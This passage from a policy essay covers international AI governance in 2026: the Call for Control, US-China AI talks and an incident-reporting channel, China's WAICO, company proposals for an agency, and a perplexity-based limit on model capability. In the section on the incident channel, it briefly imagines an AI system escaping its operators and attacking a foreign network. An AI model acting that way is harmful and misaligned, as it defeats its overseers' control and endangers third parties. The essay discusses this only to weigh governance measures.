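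Twenty-two leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed at the launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, though Stanciuc counted 21 countries. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain or France. Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

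On 28 October Stubb and Støre held an online meeting to discuss what to do next. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme in which interested countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses, as aviation authorities do. This would be a modest start, but Ernst Haas thought European integration had grown from narrow technical tasks of this kind.

Some signatories may not want much more than that. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the Call, but less than three weeks later her technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. If the Commission believes this, it has little reason to give an agency any of its new powers.

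### Guardrails without a world regulator

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. But he also told reporters that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). The two positions are compatible if Trump mainly objects to a body that could overrule him.

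Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had to stay ahead. These statements suggest that, in the game between two states, the US government values racing alone at 10 rather than 2, so inspection reports by themselves would do little to restrain it.

Trump has accepted some outside checks on developers at home. In September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement. Foreign governments would learn only what the companies or the White House chose to share.

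The administration also makes international agreements on AI when it can lead them and they don't limit American developers. In mid-November, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains (VOA, 2026). They promised to work together against theft and smuggling of the technology. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group founded in December 2025.

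Several supporters of the Call are also in this group. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both documents, and Finland and Norway, which launched the Call, are members of Pax Silica, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Membership makes sense for small countries that need American chips, but it makes it hard to imagine them shutting American models out of their markets to force Washington to join an agency.

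### What could the new Congress change?

Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections. They will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who wants much stricter AI regulation. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing. He also cites polling in which 67% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

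A law on frontier AI would still be difficult to pass. It would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, which Wiblin thinks is possible because some Republicans want regulation too. But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

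Congress has even less control over whether the United States joins an agency. Two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, but the president has to negotiate it first, and Trump's term lasts until January 2029. Wiblin guesses that it would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack to change Trump's mind or create a majority that could override him.

Congress could do preparatory work in the meantime. Wiblin suggests attaching money for the federal AI testing centre to a bill that the president can't easily veto, and questioning company staff under oath. He also thinks mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection might win support. An international body could later build on such national rules, since jurisdictional certification depends on each country having a competent regulator.

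Wiblin also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which he thinks would strengthen the American position in any treaty talks with China. Lawmakers planned to add several such measures to the annual defence bill in December, according to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*. The measures included tracking licensed chips and closing loopholes that let Chinese customers use restricted chips through cloud services. Chip tracking would also be useful for verification. But Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they can still buy, because they are trying to build their own. If they succeed, the United States will have less to offer in exchange for an agreement.

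### China's organisation in Shanghai

China already leads an international AI organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and promote cooperation so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

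These are aims, and neither Xinhua's summary of the agreement nor Xi's reported remarks at the launch mention powers such as inspections, limits on training or penalties. Xi presented WAICO as a response to developing countries that want a larger role in AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). So far WAICO looks more like a body for sharing AI's benefits than one that could restrain a developer.

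The newsletter axrlab (2026) calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to American and European interests and says there is no prospect of the whole world accepting it as legitimate. That may be too harsh, since the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Kazakhstan's president, who hopes WAICO will become a leading institution, signed the Call for Control two months later, so at least one government doesn't think it has to choose between the two. But neither WAICO, which has 29 founders but does not include the United States, nor Pax Silica can set limits for the world.

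Chinese leaders talk about safety, but they have not publicly offered to slow development. The WAICO agreement calls for "healthy and orderly development" of AI. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither position rules out building AI as fast as possible.

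China might gain more than the United States from a common limit. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some test, the best Chinese model scores 90, and both governments agree not to go beyond 100. American developers have to stop at once, while Chinese developers can keep going until they catch up. But the Chinese government would probably find inspections harder to accept, because it allows outsiders much less access to companies and officials. The United States would then object to the limit, and China to the inspections.

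The axrlab newsletter is pessimistic about any deal. Its author argues that a country that shares its AI can't be sure others will do the same, and that if AI might soon improve itself, even a small advantage could look decisive. Governments would then have reason to sabotage each other as well as refuse to cooperate. The author doubts that AI will improve itself this way, but thinks other people's belief that it will is enough to make governments afraid.

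### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They have made three commitments on AI:

| | Announced | In writing? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI | September | Yes, by both governments | The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | September | Yes, by both governments | Not working in mid-November; no later launch reported |
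| Human involvement in military decisions | November | No | No published way to check it |

The September commitments are matching announcements rather than a signed agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue", although the White House had said that the two sides agreed to use Trump's term. Neither text explains what counts as an incident or what one government would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

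The incident channel is meant to stop an accident or misunderstanding from growing into a crisis. As of 16 November it was not yet operational, and senior officials still had to contact each other directly. Bessent had said the two sides would use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods of testing advanced AI. He announced no result on either point in his reported remarks after the meeting.

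He did announce an understanding on military AI, telling CNBC the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that none of the written statements after the talks included this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

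The wording leaves open how much a person must decide. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer is "involved", but may not be deciding much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action but is much vaguer.

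Neither government has let these talks slow the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. In September, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had announced a new command for autonomous warfare. China will require export permits for certain robots from 29 December, and restrictions on some AI products may follow, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investment site.

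In early December, American officials said that hackers tied to China had probably used an advanced AI tool to break into sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to The Times of Israel's *Chinese-linked hackers said to be behind recent security breaches* (2026). An incident channel wouldn't help much with such an attack, since a government that orders one won't report it. The channel would be more useful if an AI system escaped its operators and attacked a foreign network, because the country where the system started could quickly say that it had not ordered the attack.

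A channel is also useful only if both governments answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Communication between their armed forces has since improved somewhat. They held two days of talks on crisis communications in early November and met again later that month to discuss dangerous encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree with each other.

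Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, with AI regulation among the expected topics. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the American hosts had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for that meeting. This arrangement suits the two presidents but gives the other members less chance to discuss rules that would affect them.

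### What the companies have proposed

OpenAI was one of the first developers to call for an international agency. In 2023 its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, according to the forum post *“Governance of superintelligence” by OpenAI*. The agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits and restrict the release of unsafe systems. Smaller projects would be exempt, and national governments would still decide what an AI may say.

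By May 2026 OpenAI supported a less intrusive option, an American-led body that would include China. It would develop safety tests, share information about risks and coordinate policy on dangerous uses, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report. The article doesn't mention inspectors or a power to stop a release. That may make the proposal more realistic, although China would have to accept American leadership, and Trump would have to accept a multilateral body.

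In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators would be placed inside each developer, then developers would coordinate their pace, and finally governments would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei and Altman both spoke at the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments, common tests for dangerous models, and a system for reporting serious incidents. Altman asked for common standards and faster incident reports, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei's plan may be hard to combine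 with his proposal that democracies deny chips to their adversaries, because China would be asked to help verify an agreement with countries trying to hold it back.

### A limit measured in perplexity

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits for their models, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross these limits until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to pass a specific milestone. He thought AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that progress might then outrun safety work. Altman supported the idea.

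Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ the *n*th root of (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ).

Suppose the model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity the model would have if it gave equal probability to four possible tokens at each step. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would be promising not to go below a certain perplexity.

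A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute threshold because it still applies if better methods let a developer reach the same perplexity with a third of the compute. Developers can also measure perplexity during training and stop before they reach the limit.

But they would have to agree on exactly how to measure it. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, 1 in 2²⁰⁰. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens, its perplexity is 2², or 4. If the other splits it into 80 longer tokens, its perplexity is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, even though it predicts the passage equally well. Measuring uncertainty per character rather than per token would solve this. The test passages would also have to stay secret, since a model trained on them would get an unrealistically good score.

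A bigger problem is that a model's skill at predicting text isn't a direct measure of how dangerous it is. Developers can train a finished model further to write code or hack into computers, and it may become much better at this without predicting ordinary text any better. This is presumably one reason Pachocki wants other measurements too. If developers don't trust each other, someone still has to check that each company is testing its best model.

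### Are the companies looking after themselves?

When OpenAI called for an international agency in 2023, some forum readers were unimpressed. The company wanted international control of superintelligence, but it also wrote that trying to stop superintelligence from being created would be risky and difficult, and it kept building more capable models. One commenter asked why OpenAI didn't offer to limit its growth in compute together with other developers while governments negotiated. Another replied that rivals would overtake any company that held back alone.

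One commenter called OpenAI's logic "obviously self-serving" but thought its best version was fairly strong. In that version, if careful developers stop while chips keep improving, a less careful one can later use those chips to make a sudden leap. A critic answered that OpenAI's success had drawn money and chipmakers into the field, which made such a leap more likely.

The companies' rivals have a more commercial complaint, that an agency could burden newcomers with rules the leaders helped to write. The FTC's chairman and Cohere's co-founder had the same fear about an antitrust exemption. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his greatest worry was powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries. He called for more openness, including mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents do. He too has a commercial interest, because his company hosts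 open models.

The companies' best reply is that a high threshold would mostly restrict them. Under OpenAI's 2023 plan, a start-up with a small model would face no inspections, while OpenAI would face many. The leader could also lose its lead under a common limit, since others could catch up while it waited. But the limit might protect the leaders' profits by sparing them an expensive race.

Readers can judge the proposals without settling the companies' motives. In October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a call for an international body that would keep a register of security incidents and set standards for containing AI systems that can hack. They thought voluntary promises weren't enough. Most scientists have less to gain from such rules than a developer does. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign,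 and has argued that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures.

### Steps towards an agency or substitutes for one?

Some governments already cooperate through national institutes that test AI models. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to work on common testing methods. The United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya were among the founders, but China was not. An agency would need common tests and people who can run them, and the institutes have both. Under jurisdictional certification, they could inspect developers at home while the agency checked their work.

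The national AI institutes don't yet have the independence to serve as the start of an international agency. For a time in 2026, the Trump administration stopped American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. It lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA. The British institute was in much the same position as foreign customers during the June cut-off, because its access depended on a decision in Washington. Euratom's inspectors, by contrast, have a legal right to enter nuclear sites. If the institutes got similar rights, and a Chinese institute joined, their network would look much more like the start of an agency.

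Incident reporting may be the easiest place to begin. The Call's signatories, Altman, Amodei and the 400 scientists all want it, and the US and Chinese governments have agreed to a version of it. Governments agreed to similar reporting for nuclear accidents within months of Chernobyl. Incident reporting needs no inspectors and doesn't require anyone to slow down. But because it requires so little, a government could join a scheme, say that it had acted on AI safety, and refuse everything else.

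Agreements between two rivals can grow into global ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1967 they presented identical drafts of what became the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most other countries eventually joined. They could agree because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China similarly share an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. But the United States and the Soviet Union exempted themselves from full inspection, and the United States and China might seek the same exemption in an AI agreement.
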